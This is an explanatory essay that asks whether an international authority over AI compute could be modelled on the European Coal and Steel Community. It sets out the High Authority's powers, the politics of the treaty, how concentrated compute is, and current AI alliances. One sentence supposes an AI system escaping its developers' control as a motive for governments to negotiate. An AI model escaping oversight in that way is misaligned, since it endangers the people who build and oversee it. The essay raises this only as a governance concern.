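# Could a supranational authority over AI compute work like the European Coal and Steel Community?

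## What did the coal and steel pool do, and what would pooling compute mean?

The European Coal and Steel Community was an international organisation that governed the coal and steel industries of Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. The six governments signed its founding treaty in Paris on 18 April 1951. The treaty took effect in July 1952 for a fixed term of fifty years and expired in July 2002. The Community's executive, the High Authority, had nine members who took no instructions from any government. It could tax, inspect and fine companies directly. The European Union later grew out of the Community.

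Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, had proposed the pool on 9 May 1950, five years after the Second World War ended. Coal and steel were then the materials of war, and the regions that produced them had spent generations making munitions and suffering from their use. In the text reproduced in the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, he argued that placing French and German coal and steel production under one authority would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

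Some writers on AI now reason in a similar way about compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems, and the processing they supply. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) describes compute as the most prominent regulatory lever in both existing laws and proposed international agreements. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes gathering most of the computing power behind the strongest AI systems into a few secure facilities, under an international organisation that would initially use "ECSC-style decision-making".

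The Community is an unusual precedent for an AI institution. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) gives examples of the bodies and treaties on which scholars have modelled international AI institutions, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's climate panel, the physics laboratory CERN and various arms control agreements, but not the Community. Unlike aviation's standard-setters and the climate panel, the Community could give orders to private companies and collect fines from those that disobeyed. People who think controlling AI will require such a power can consult the Community's fifty-year record.

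### A common market with a strong regulator

The coal and steel pool was mainly a common market among six states, and it did not transfer ownership of their mines and mills. Article 83 of the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) left the ownership of companies unchanged, whether private or public. The treaty abolished customs duties and import quotas on coal and steel among the six, along with state subsidies, price discrimination and agreements to divide markets. The High Authority enforced these rules but owned no mines or steelworks. Article 5 told the Community to work with "limited direct intervention", and to act directly on production only when circumstances made it "absolutely necessary".

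The Community was also meant to expand production. Schuman contrasted his plan with the international cartels, which restricted output to keep profits high, and the treaty's goals included more production, modern plant and the lowest possible prices. Many proposals to control compute aim to restrict rather than expand. The Community had powers to restrict too, but its founders wrote them as exceptions for bad times, so its fifty years provide less evidence about restraint than their length would suggest.

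The High Authority worked alongside four other bodies and had nine members. Governments chose eight of them by agreement, and those eight elected the ninth. No more than two members could share a nationality, and none could hold an interest in a coal or steel business while in office or for three years afterwards.

The High Authority needed the consent of the Council, which had one minister from each government, for its strongest measures. A proposal passed with a majority of the states, but only if that majority included at least one that produced a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel by value, so the small states could not pass a measure against all the large ones. If the ministers split three to three, the High Authority could maintain its proposal through a second reading and pass it with the votes of two such producers.

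National parliaments normally chose the Assembly's 78 delegates from among their own members. The Assembly supervised the High Authority but did not legislate. It could force the whole High Authority to resign by a two-thirds vote of censure on the annual report. The Court, with seven judges, heard complaints from governments, the Council and companies. It could annul a decision for lack of legal authority, serious procedural faults, breach of the treaty or abuse of power, but it normally could not review the High Authority's assessment of the economic facts. The Consultative Committee had between thirty and fifty-one members, divided equally among producers, workers, and a third group of consumers and dealers. The High Authority had to consult the Committee before making many of its decisions but could ignore its advice.

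The treaty uses the word "supranational" for the functions of the High Authority's members. A supranational body can make decisions that bind states and companies without each government's agreement. For example, when the High Authority fined a steelmaker, Article 92 made the decision enforceable in the company's country through that country's ordinary legal procedures. A minister there certified that the document was authentic but could not review whether the fine was justified, and only the Court could suspend enforcement.

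An intergovernmental body acts only through agreement among governments, and each government keeps its own enforcement power. One current example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on arms and on technologies with military uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as working through transparency, peer pressure and shared norms, without legal enforcement. Other members can object if one of them allows a sensitive shipment.

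The Community was only partly supranational. Its High Authority could fine a company without anyone's approval, but treaty amendments normally needed ratification by all six states, and admitting a new member required a unanimous Council vote. The term "supranational" therefore fits particular powers better than whole organisations.

### Compute, training runs and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In a training run, chips pass huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and correct the numbers repeatedly until its output improves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of a system into development, which includes training, and deployment, when people use the finished model. Training uses more compute than any other part of development and often occupies thousands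 of chips in a single large data centre. The compute a run needs depends on the model's size and design, the amount of data, the number of passes over that data and the training method.

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes the number of FLOP, which is a quantity, from FLOP per second, which is the rate at which a chip or data centre can work. The two are often confused. A machine that performs a quadrillion (10¹⁵) FLOP per second performs 86,400 quadrillion FLOP in a day.

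The largest training run of known size is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public data on AI. A machine doing a quadrillion operations per second would need almost 16,000 years to do that much computation. A hundred thousand such machines, running at full speed without faults, would need about 58 days. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

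Lawmakers already use both measures. The European Union's AI Act uses a quantity, placing extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, also used a rate. Ansari recounts that it required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second if their internal network was fast enough.

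The choice of number is political, because a compute threshold can trigger either a reporting duty or a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. According to the *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants such a ban, the treaty would monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁴. Grok 4's training used about five hundred times the upper limit, and a ban at that limit would have stopped most of the current industry.

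An authority that monitored only training runs would miss a growing share of what compute does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a finished model use more computing power on each answer.

Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects rival definitions. Some are based on capability relative to today's best models, some on the capacity for severe harm, and some on a FLOP threshold, while one view is that the phrase is hype. Companies adopted the relative definition in the safety commitments they made at the 2024 Seoul summit. That definition is awkward for a regulator because the frontier moves every few months. The coal and steel treaty listed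 its products in an annex, and the Council could add to the list only by unanimous vote. A body with that rule and a mandate over "frontier AI" would soon be regulating models that were no longer at the frontier.

### Four levels of control

"Pooling compute" can mean anything from a shared register of chips to a shared laboratory. These meanings can be divided into four levels of increasing ambition.

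1. Reporting and inspection. Owners declare what they have and how they use it, and a common body checks. The High Authority could demand information from coal and steel companies and send officials to verify it, with the same rights as a national tax inspector. For AI, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute among customers, safety work and research on more capable models, and have an independent auditor verify the figures.

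2. Licences and quotas on private owners. The owner keeps the asset but needs permission for some uses of it, or must stay under a ceiling. Coal and steel companies needed prior authorisation for most mergers, and in a "manifest crisis", the treaty's term for a collapse in demand, the High Authority could impose production quotas. Larsen and Dean's second step belongs here: a cap, 15 per cent in their main example, on the share of compute that goes into making models more capable.

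3. Allocation of the resource by a common body. The body decides who receives how much. Article 59 provided for this when coal or steel ran seriously short.

4. Joint ownership or joint development. States buy or build the resource together and run it together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) suggests that countries other than the United States and China combine their computing infrastructure to train frontier models of their own.

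A monitoring-only model stops at level 1 and leaves enforcement to states. The usual template is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and reports violations for governments to act on. Existing AI law does less than this. Ansari points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures and have no independent technical means of checking them. Pooled control begins at level 2, where a common body decides how much of the resource its owners may produce or use.

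The Community belongs mainly at level 2, though in ordinary years it did less than that suggests. It gathered information, made companies publish their prices, and ruled on mergers and cartels. Before imposing quotas, the High Authority had to find that a manifest crisis existed and that milder measures would not be enough, then consult the Consultative Committee, and then get the Council's consent.

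In a serious shortage, the Community could move up to level 3. The ministers were to set priorities and divide the supply by unanimous vote. If they failed to agree, the treaty required the High Authority to divide the coal and steel among the member states itself. The Community did little at level 4. The High Authority could lend companies money for investment and fund research whose results were open to everyone in the Community, but the plants stayed with their owners. The coal and steel record therefore offers little guidance for a joint international AI laboratory, for which CERN is a better precedent.

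Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute differently, into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Their "allocation" is broader than level 3 because it covers any means of influencing who builds which systems and when, including subsidies and a joint "megaproject".

### Five tests

The treaty shows what the High Authority was allowed to do. We need to answer five more questions to judge whether the arrangement worked and whether a compute authority (a hypothetical international body with binding powers over compute) could work like it.

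One question is whether the necessary states would join, because compute is very unevenly spread. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of world capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. A compute authority made up of the Community's six founders would govern a small fraction of world capacity, and any authority without the United States would miss most of it.

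Whether the authority could bind companies directly also matters, because governments own little AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. An authority that could give orders only to governments would depend on Washington to pass them on to these companies.

Binding governments is a separate test from binding companies, and probably a harder one. A company that refuses to pay a fine faces bailiffs, but a government that subsidises its own steelworks or hides a military data centre controls the bailiffs who would enforce a penalty against it.

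The fourth test concerns regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulator's decisions for its own benefit. The Community's design left it open to this. Producers filled a third of the Consultative Committee, and under Article 48 the High Authority normally had to turn to producers' associations for the information it needed. An AI authority would also start out dependent on industry for information, because companies know far more about their own training runs than any official does.

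The last question is whether the controlled resource would remain important. A coal regulator would have little to regulate if the economy stopped burning coal. Ansari lists more efficient algorithms and training spread across many sites among the main threats to any regime based on compute. If developers next year can reach a dangerous capability with a tenth of the FLOP needed today, a quota based on this year's figures would not stop them.

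## Why did six governments accept it, and would today's AI powers?

The Community replaced a system of international control that both France and West Germany had come to dislike. That system covered the Ruhr, Europe's most industrialised region, whose coal fed steelworks in France, Belgium and Luxembourg as well as Germany. Krupp and other Ruhr companies had armed Germany in both world wars, and after 1945 France wanted to put the region's mines and steelworks under international ownership. Britain and the United States, which jointly ran that part of occupied Germany, refused because they wanted its industry to help rebuild western Europe, so France had to accept a weaker form of international control.

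### The International Authority for the Ruhr

In April 1949 the United States, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to set up an International Authority for the Ruhr. The agreement's terms appear in CVCE's *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr (London, 28 April 1949)* (2013), from a Luxembourg archive on European integration. The Authority divided the region's coal, steel and coke (the baked coal that blast furnaces burn) between German use and export by setting minimum amounts that Germany had to offer abroad. It could order changes to German freight rates, prices, quotas and tariffs that discriminated against foreign buyers. To check that Germany obeyed, it could demand reports, examine witnesses and inspect company records and plants.

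The Authority could not enforce its decisions itself. It sent them to the occupation authorities, who carried them out and could change export allocations that conflicted with agreements among the occupying powers. Once the occupation controls ended, the German government was to carry out the decisions, and the other members could declare it in default if it failed to do so.

In the International Authority for the Ruhr, the United States, Britain, France and Germany had three votes each, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had one each. Most decisions needed eight of the fifteen votes. France and the Benelux countries together had only six, so France could not win a vote without American, British or German support. CVCE's *The Ruhr question* describes French dissatisfaction with a body that the Americans and British dominated.

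Germans complained, more simply, that the Authority governed only German industry. At first the occupying powers even cast Germany's votes. Many Germans saw the Authority as part of the occupation, through which France exploited the Ruhr while continuing to dismantle competing German plants. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, was willing to join but wanted the same regime extended to the industrial regions of France, Belgium and Luxembourg.

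The Korean War, which began in June 1950, brought a new coal shortage. In the first three quarters of 1951 the other members outvoted the Germans on how much coal Germany had to export. By that autumn the Allies worried that open quarrels would hurt the coal and steel treaty's chances in the parliaments that still had to ratify it, so they moved the coal negotiations out of the Authority.

### What France and West Germany gained

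Schuman's proposal of May 1950 came from Jean Monnet, head of France's planning commission, whose small team drafted it in a few weeks. The first two drafts covered only France and Germany. In the final text, reproduced by the European Union, Schuman invited any willing European country to join and promised coal and steel to all members "on identical terms". He also proposed that an arbitrator settle deadlocks in the negotiations and that a United Nations representative report publicly on the new organisation twice a year.

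Monnet's private reasoning was less idealistic. In *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan*, US Secretary of State Acheson (1950) relayed notes on the memorandum Monnet wrote for the French cabinet on 3 May. Monnet thought French steel could not compete with German steel, partly because of the price of coal. At the time, the occupying powers capped German steel output at 11.1 million tons a year. Monnet expected Germany to ask for 14 million, and France to resist and then give way because the Americans would insist. He expected German dumping, French tariffs, a return of the pre-war cartels and a German drift towards the Soviet bloc to follow.

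France was about to lose its control over German industry anyway. The pool gave it a lasting claim on Ruhr coal in exchange, but French companies would have to follow the same rules as German ones. Etienne Hirsch, Monnet's deputy, told the Americans that perhaps a fifth of French coal capacity would have to close. Monnet's group did not consult the French steel industry, which complained loudly when it found out.

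West Germany gained equal status. Schuman promised Adenauer that the Ruhr Authority would end once the common market in coal and steel existed, and the Allies wound it up in 1952. Adenauer announced his support so soon after Schuman's statement that Acheson's informants found it embarrassing. Some Germans distrusted the offer, since Schuman had also said that the High Authority would respect the Ruhr Authority's powers while they lasted. CVCE's *The International Authority for the Ruhr* lists a German cartoon from June 1950 in which "German Michel", who stands for the ordinary German, is chained to Schuman and asks where Schuman is taking him. But Adenauer had to choose between foreign control of German industry alone and common control of every member's industry. His government gained some power by joining, whereas one that already ran its own coal and steel would have lost some.

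The smaller members bargained too. Belgian and Luxembourg steelmakers depended on Ruhr coal, but many Belgian mines were too expensive to survive open competition. In late December 1950 an American official said that temporary protection for those mines and the rules against cartels were the two obstacles still holding up the treaty.

### The American role

The United States never joined the Community, but the treaty might have failed without it. As an occupying power, it had the means to reorganise the Ruhr's industry, and France would not let Germany in as an equal until someone did. The French feared that German steel companies which owned coal mines could deprive French competitors of fuel. On 16 May 1950, a week after Schuman's announcement, the Allied High Commission, through which the three Western powers supervised West Germany, adopted a law to break up the big coal and steel combines.

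John McCloy, the American High Commissioner, gave the job to his general counsel, Robert Bowie, a Harvard law professor. *America's role in the creation of Europe's postwar prosperity*, by Thomas Remington in Engelsberg Ideas, sets out the terms Bowie negotiated. Twelve giant steel companies became twenty-four, and the owners escaped expropriation. A steel company could own mines, but only enough to supply 75 per cent of its coal. The High Commission approved the plan on 29 March 1951, and the six governments signed the treaty twenty days later.

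German ministers and industrialists objected to anti-cartel rules that bound only Germans. German coal producers, who sold through a single agency, pointed out that France and the Netherlands had state coal companies. The treaty therefore included competition rules that applied to all six countries. In an interview with the Jean Monnet Foundation (1981), Bowie recalled that Monnet asked him to draft a couple of articles after learning he had taught antitrust law. A French lawyer then put the drafts into treaty language, and they became the articles on cartels and on mergers and market dominance. Bowie added that the initiative had been Monnet's. An American draftsman was useful to Monnet because some Americans suspected that the whole plan was a cartel with official backing.

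*The United States and the Schuman Plan* (1996) goes further and calls the Community the product of a bargain between West Germany and America, in which France needed American help. It also concludes that the safeguards against the Ruhr combines proved unnecessary and unenforceable, which may partly explain why the Community got on so well. If so, the American guarantee mattered most before the treaty took effect, when it made the French willing to sign.

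### Who refused

In 1949 Britain accounted for 37 per cent of the output of Europe's main producing countries, according to CVCE's *The Schuman Plan and Franco-British relations*. Two days after Schuman's announcement, Prime Minister Clement Attlee welcomed it in the House of Commons. But the two governments disagreed over the terms for negotiating. France wanted every participant to accept in principle, before talks began, that a new authority would make decisions binding on governments. In a communiqué of 3 June, which CVCE (1997) reproduces, the British government replied that it wanted to help work out the details first and hoped that a scheme it could join would emerge.

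British ministers had few details of the French plan. The economic historian Alan Milward finds that Monnet's team deliberately left the High Authority's make-up and powers vague to keep attention on peace between France and Germany. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, was annoyed, with some reason, because Britain was one of the three powers that controlled German steel and France had not told it about the plan in advance.

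Britain's first counter-proposal was for a meeting of ministers to decide how the talks should run. France turned this down and went ahead with five other countries, according to a news report of 4 June in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers. In August Harold Macmillan, then an opposition politician, took a fuller alternative to the assembly of the Council of Europe. His high authority would have answered to a committee of ministers, which would have made the pool intergovernmental. Monnet rejected this because he cared most about the authority's independence from governments.

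The Netherlands had joined the talks on softer terms, reserving its freedom to leave if the plan turned out to be impracticable. In the Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *Schuman Plan*, Anthony Eden proposed for the opposition that Britain enter on the same condition. The government answered that it could not take part on terms that committed it to the pool in advance. Milward recounts that by mid-July, British policy was to associate with whatever the six created without becoming a member.

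Monnet's condition therefore kept out western Europe's largest producer. It also meant that the governments that joined the talks had already conceded the hardest point or, in the Dutch case, had agreed to try.

Charles de Gaulle, who was out of office, objected for other reasons. He had wanted a European confederation that would use the Ruhr's resources largely on French terms, and he thought the French government should dominate the pool but was too weak to do so. He also thought the Community's institutions lacked a mandate because no European referendum had approved them. His followers in the National Assembly voted against ratification.

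### Interest, ideals or pressure?

Historians disagree about which of these motives mattered most. Milward argues in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe, 1945–51* (1984) that it was national interest. He says that France's plan to modernise its industry depended on German coal and coke, and that the pool was a way to save that plan after the policy of keeping Germany weak had failed. Monnet's forecast about the 14 million tons fits this account very well. So does the fact that governments spent the last weeks of 1950 haggling over protection for Belgium's loss-making mines.

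There is also evidence for the idealist explanation. Schuman called the pool a first step towards a European federation, which suggests he wanted more than cheap coke. Monnet told Adenauer that the plan's purpose was political, and Adenauer answered in May 1950 that it was a moral task. Bowie, who spent two or three days a week at the negotiations, remembered Monnet and the chief German delegate, Walter Hallstein, treating disagreements as joint problems to solve. He put this down partly to timing. The war had discredited nationalism in France, and the new West German state was barely a year old, so neither country had many entrenched officials to defend the old ways. He thought the negotiators would have had much less freedom a few years later.

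The best evidence for American pressure is the break-up of the Ruhr combines, which France wanted but could not have achieved alone. In another interview held by the Jean Monnet Foundation, a speaker reports that Monnet admitted the pool would never have existed without the United States. But the French came up with the plan. Bowie, who worked on German coal and steel every day, was surprised to hear of it after Schuman had announced it.

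These explanations conflict less than they seem to. National interest explains why France and West Germany both wanted a new deal on coal, and American power explains why they could agree on its terms. Neither explains why they created an independent High Authority, when another council of ministers might have divided the coal just as well. Monnet's federal ambitions and his impatience with how little Europe's existing intergovernmental bodies had achieved explain that better. This is slightly discouraging for anyone hoping to copy the Community, because it suggests that shared interests alone could have produced a much weaker institution.

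### Would the same bargain work for compute?

Compute is far more concentrated than coal and steel were, with about three-quarters of world capacity in the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo by 29 authors, cites Epoch AI for that share and also gives a count for October 2025. The United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, while China had 231,000 and the other six members of the G7 group of rich democracies had 79,000 combined. The memo puts expected investment in AI infrastructure in 2025 at more than $300 billion for American companies and nearly $100 billion for China, compared with European Union commitments of a little over €20 billion spread across several years.

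The Community could manage without Britain because its purpose was to settle matters between France and Germany, which were both members. A compute authority would be meant to control what the most powerful AI developers do, most of which are American.

The United States is also in nearly the opposite position from West Germany in 1950. Adenauer accepted common control of German industry because Allied officials already controlled it. No foreign inspector visits American data centres, and no treaty caps what American companies may build. If Washington joined a body with the High Authority's powers, it would give up freedom it now has and recover no lost sovereignty in return.

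Today's AI powers also have no outside sponsor. In 1951 the United States could reorganise German industry by law, reassure France and help draft competition rules for six countries without being bound by the result. No state has comparable power over the United States today. The easiest role for the United States would again be to back a pool among its allies without joining it. But on the October 2025 count, a pool of the other G7 members would govern less than a tenth as much compute as the United States has.

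Other countries do have something to trade. American AI companies rely on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines, much as French steelmakers relied on Ruhr coke. Taiwan and the Netherlands could ask for a say over compute in return for steady supplies, but they also rely on American military protection, which limits how hard they can bargain.

All this assumes that Washington's view of its interests will stay the same, but France's changed. In 1949 France was still trying to restrict German industry, and a year later it proposed equality because it expected to lose the power to impose those restrictions. An American government that expected China to catch up might similarly prefer to bind both countries while it could still shape the terms. Fear of losing control of AI could give it a further reason to do so, because a system that escaped its developers' control would endanger the country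 that built it as well as everyone else. MIRI's draft treaty, which relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, depends on both governments coming to believe this.

Fear of a rival is a good reason to think a leading power might negotiate, but a weaker reason to expect a supranational authority, because rivals can sign an arms control treaty and keep enforcement in their own hands. France and West Germany had a common protector that wanted them to agree, while the United States and China have none. Fear can also give a government that believes it can stay ahead a reason to build faster instead.

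Waiting for the fear to grow can also make an agreement harder to reach. In the autumn of 1950, after the Korean War led the Americans to want German troops, the French newspaper *Le Monde* observed that rearmament had strengthened Germany's bargaining position in the coal and steel talks. The treaty took another seven months. A country whose position is improving has less reason to sign, and the American position in compute is already much stronger than Germany's ever was in steel.

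### The alignments of 2026

Governments are forming groups around AI, but most of these groups leave their members' powers unchanged. The American-led group, Pax Silica, is an alliance to secure the AI supply chain. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that Washington wanted to widen it into an economic security pact and have members endorse the change in San Francisco on 15 November. European Union countries objected to vague definitions, to the wording on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and to the risk that the pact would limit their freedom to regulate. The complaint about vagueness resembles Bevin's in 1950, though Washington was asking for much less than Monnet had. Pax Silica coordinates national policies and has no executive that could overrule a member or fine a company.

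China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat. The proposal is for intergovernmental cooperation on AI development and rules. It would not give a common body power over Chinese data centres or those of any other country.

Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact", which it will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) describes an agreement covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The disclosure and checks could be the start of a monitoring system, but the compact is currently a set of principles for governments to adopt and transfers no authority.

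EuroHPC, the European supercomputer network that Canada is joining, is the exception. The European Union and participating countries use this legal body to buy supercomputers together and share time on them, so its members have handed over some real decisions about who uses a machine and for how long. But those decisions cover only computers that the members pay for, and EuroHPC has no authority over how private companies use their own data centres. Jupiter, the network's large machine in Germany, has about 24,000 AI chips, a small fraction of the American total.

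## What could the High Authority order a company to do?

Unlike EuroHPC, the High Authority had power over private companies. It could order a mine or steelworks that it neither owned nor financed to open its books, publish its prices, pay a tax or cut its output. Each power had its own conditions and maximum fine. There were also gaps between the powers. For instance, the High Authority could not stop a steelmaker from building a new mill with its own money.

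Article 14 of the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* allowed the High Authority to issue decisions, recommendations and opinions. A decision was binding in every detail. A recommendation set a binding goal but left the method to the recipient. An opinion was not binding. The High Authority's nine members adopted all three by majority vote and had to give reasons. An order to one company took effect when the company received it, and a general rule took effect on publication.

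| Power (articles) | When it applied | Who else had to agree | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and inspection (47, 86) | Whenever its work required it | Nobody | 1% of annual turnover, plus 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay |
| Levy on production (49–50) | Every year | Nobody up to 1%; two-thirds of the Council above that | Surcharge of 5% for each quarter of delay |
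| Blocking outside finance for an investment (54) | The plan relied on subsidy, protection or discrimination | Nobody | The sum wrongly spent |
| Production quotas (58) | Manifest crisis | The Council | The value of the excess production |
| Allocation (59) | Serious shortage | The Council unanimously or, if it could not agree, nobody | Twice the value of goods not made, not delivered or diverted |
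| Price lists and price limits (60–61, 64) | Lists at all times; minimum prices only in a present or imminent crisis | Nobody | Twice the value of the irregular sales, and double that for a repeat offence |
| Cartels (65) | Any agreement that restricted competition | Nobody | Twice the turnover on the products concerned, or 10% of annual turnover plus 20% of daily turnover per day if the aim was to limit output, technology or investment |
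| Mergers (66) | Any merger above an exempt size | Nobody in individual cases | Usually 10 to 15% of the value of the assets, and a forced break-up |

The High Authority often had to consult the Council of Ministers or the Consultative Committee even where it did not need their agreement. For example, it could set a maximum price for coal after hearing the ministers' objections, but it needed their votes to limit how much coal a mine produced.

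### Information and inspection

The High Authority's inspectors had the same powers as national tax officials, so what they could do in a steelworks depended on which country it was in. The High Authority had to tell that country's government about each inspection, and national officials could go along to help. It also had to keep companies' trade secrets, including their production costs, and a company could sue for damages if it disclosed them.

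The High Authority could fine a steelmaker that sold 365 million francs' worth of steel a year, or a million a day, 3.65 million francs for hiding its figures. It could add 50,000 francs for each further day the company refused to provide them, so after 73 days the daily payments would equal the original fine. Under Article 82, only sales of coal and steel products counted towards the turnover used to calculate these penalties.

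The High Authority had few people to do this work. In its *Report on the Situation of the Community* (1953), it put its staff at 280, about a fifth of them interpreters and translators. The levy applied to 574 mining companies and 434 iron and steel companies, according to De Feo (2015) in *A History of Budgetary Powers and Politics in the EU*. Excluding interpreters and translators, the High Authority had fewer than one official for every four of these companies, and those officials also had to deal with transport rates, labour, investment and cartels. It therefore depended heavily on what companies told it. About 300 outsiders sat on its preparatory commissions and gave it information on supplies, investment and prices.

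### The levy

The levy gave the High Authority an income that no government could withhold. It was a percentage of the average value of each product, and it paid for administration, research, the backing of loans, and help for workers who lost their jobs to new machinery. Maufort explains in *The resources of the ECSC* that companies paid the Community directly and attached a statement justifying the amount. Twenty banks collected the money.

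Companies began paying a levy on their production on 1 January 1953. According to De Feo, the rate was 0.3 per cent at first, 0.9 per cent from July 1953, 0.45 per cent in 1956, 0.35 per cent in 1957 and 0.2 per cent in 1963. The 0.9 per cent rate helped build up a reserve. Maufort gives later rates of 0.31 per cent for 1980 and 0.29 per cent for 1991. The levy fell to zero in 1998, when the Community had enough money to last until the treaty expired.

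German and Dutch coal mines paid a second, temporary levy to help Belgian and Italian mines adjust to competition. The High Authority's first general report, *Activities of the Community* (1953), set it at 1.1 per cent of the mines' receipts. The levy was to cover half of a fund of 33 million units of account, each worth one US dollar, and the Belgian and Italian governments were to cover the rest. De Feo mistakenly treats the levy as a rebate for German and Dutch companies. By these figures, German and Dutch mines took in about $1.5 billion a year, so the general levy, at 0.9 per cent, would have raised roughly $13.5 million a year from them alone.

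The High Authority could legally raise the levy rate to 1 per cent at any time, but it had less freedom politically. In 1955 it consulted the Council before lowering the levy, although the treaty did not require it to. It did not tell the Assembly, which accused it of giving up its independence. From 1957 the High Authority consulted the Assembly too, and in the early 1960s it adopted the 0.3 per cent rate that a parliamentary committee had asked for.

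The 1978 budget was a harder test, because it was about 32 million units short. The European Commission, which had by then taken over the High Authority's powers, could have raised the levy from 0.29 to 0.38 per cent without a vote by the ministers. But steel was in crisis, and the European Parliament unanimously opposed a higher tax on it. The member states made a special contribution instead, which gave them back some influence over the budget. The Community's tax base had weakened just when the industry needed more help. A levy on compute would be better timed, at least at first, because it would raise the most money while companies were building fastest.

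### Loans and investment plans

The High Authority could also borrow money, but only to re-lend it. A US State Department record of January 1954 shows that it wanted about $400 million from the American government because European savers could not supply enough. It got $100 million under an agreement dated 23 April 1954 in the UK Parliament's treaty database. According to the *Report by the Department of State*, the loan was meant to show American support for European unity. The loan's terms required the High Authority to lend in ways consistent with a market free of national barriers and private obstruction to competition.

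According to De Feo, three-quarters of the American money went into industry and a quarter into workers' housing. The High Authority's loans were not supposed to exceed 30 per cent of the cost of an investment, and they carried much less interest than similar loans in most countries. Borrowing grew into one of the Community's main activities. Tosolini (2024), in *The borrowing policy of the European Coal and Steel Community*, puts the total borrowed between 1954 and 1997 at up to $26 billion.

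Cheap loans gave the High Authority some influence over what companies built. Its power to forbid investment was much weaker. Under Article 54 it could require companies to submit their plans in advance, and it could publish a list of its opinions on them. A company could normally ignore an unfavorable opinion, but the opinion became a binding decision if the plan needed subsidies, protection or discrimination that the treaty prohibited. The company could then still build, but only with its own funds and not with bank loans or government money.

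This would be a serious gap in any attempt to limit compute. The largest AI companies can pay for a lot of construction from their own profits, so loans on the Community's scale would not influence them much. A compute authority that wanted to stop a data centre would need a power that the High Authority never had.

### Production quotas

The High Authority could limit what companies produced at their existing plants, but only in a manifest crisis and with the Council's consent. If it did nothing, a government could take the matter to the Council, which could force the High Authority to act by a unanimous vote of its ministers.

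Article 58 also gave the High Authority a milder option than imposing a fixed ceiling. It could set a reference level of output and charge companies for every ton they produced above it. The money would go to companies whose production had fallen below the level the plan envisaged, mainly to protect jobs.

Quotas were easier to end than to start. If the High Authority proposed ending them, they ended unless the Council voted unanimously to keep them. If a government made the proposal, a majority vote was enough to keep them. The founders wanted quotas to be temporary, though the steel quotas of the 1980s lasted for years.

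### Who gets what in a shortage?

Article 59 dealt with shortages of coal or steel. It is the treaty's closest equivalent to a rule for sharing scarce compute.

1. The High Authority consulted the Consultative Committee and found a serious shortage that milder measures, such as working with governments to influence consumption, could not deal with.

2. It reported this to the Council and proposed measures. Only a unanimous Council could stop it from doing so, which meant that one minister could keep the procedure going. If the High Authority failed to act, a government could raise the matter, and the Council could recognise the shortage by a unanimous vote.

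3. The ministers then had to agree unanimously on which uses came first, and on how much should go to the coal and steel industries, to exports and to other consumers. If they agreed, the High Authority drew up production programmes that companies had to carry out.

4. If they could not agree, the High Authority divided the supply among the member states itself. It had to look at each country's consumption and exports and ignore where the coal or steel was produced. Each government then distributed its country's share, after consulting the High Authority about the amounts for export and for the coal and steel industries.

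5. Whichever way the division came about, the High Authority decided how much each coal or steel company received from the amount set aside for those industries.

The fourth step weakens the veto. When a decision needs unanimity, a government can usually preserve the status quo by voting no. Under Article 59, a government that voted no handed the decision to the High Authority. West Germany had a reason to negotiate because it could not keep Ruhr coal at home by blocking a deal. The same rule for compute could give a country with few data centres a share of the processing done in another country.

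If a government gave its steelmakers too little coal from its share and the Community's steel output fell as a result, the High Authority had to reduce that country's next steel allocation by the same amount. It could also restrict exports from the Community with the Council's consent.

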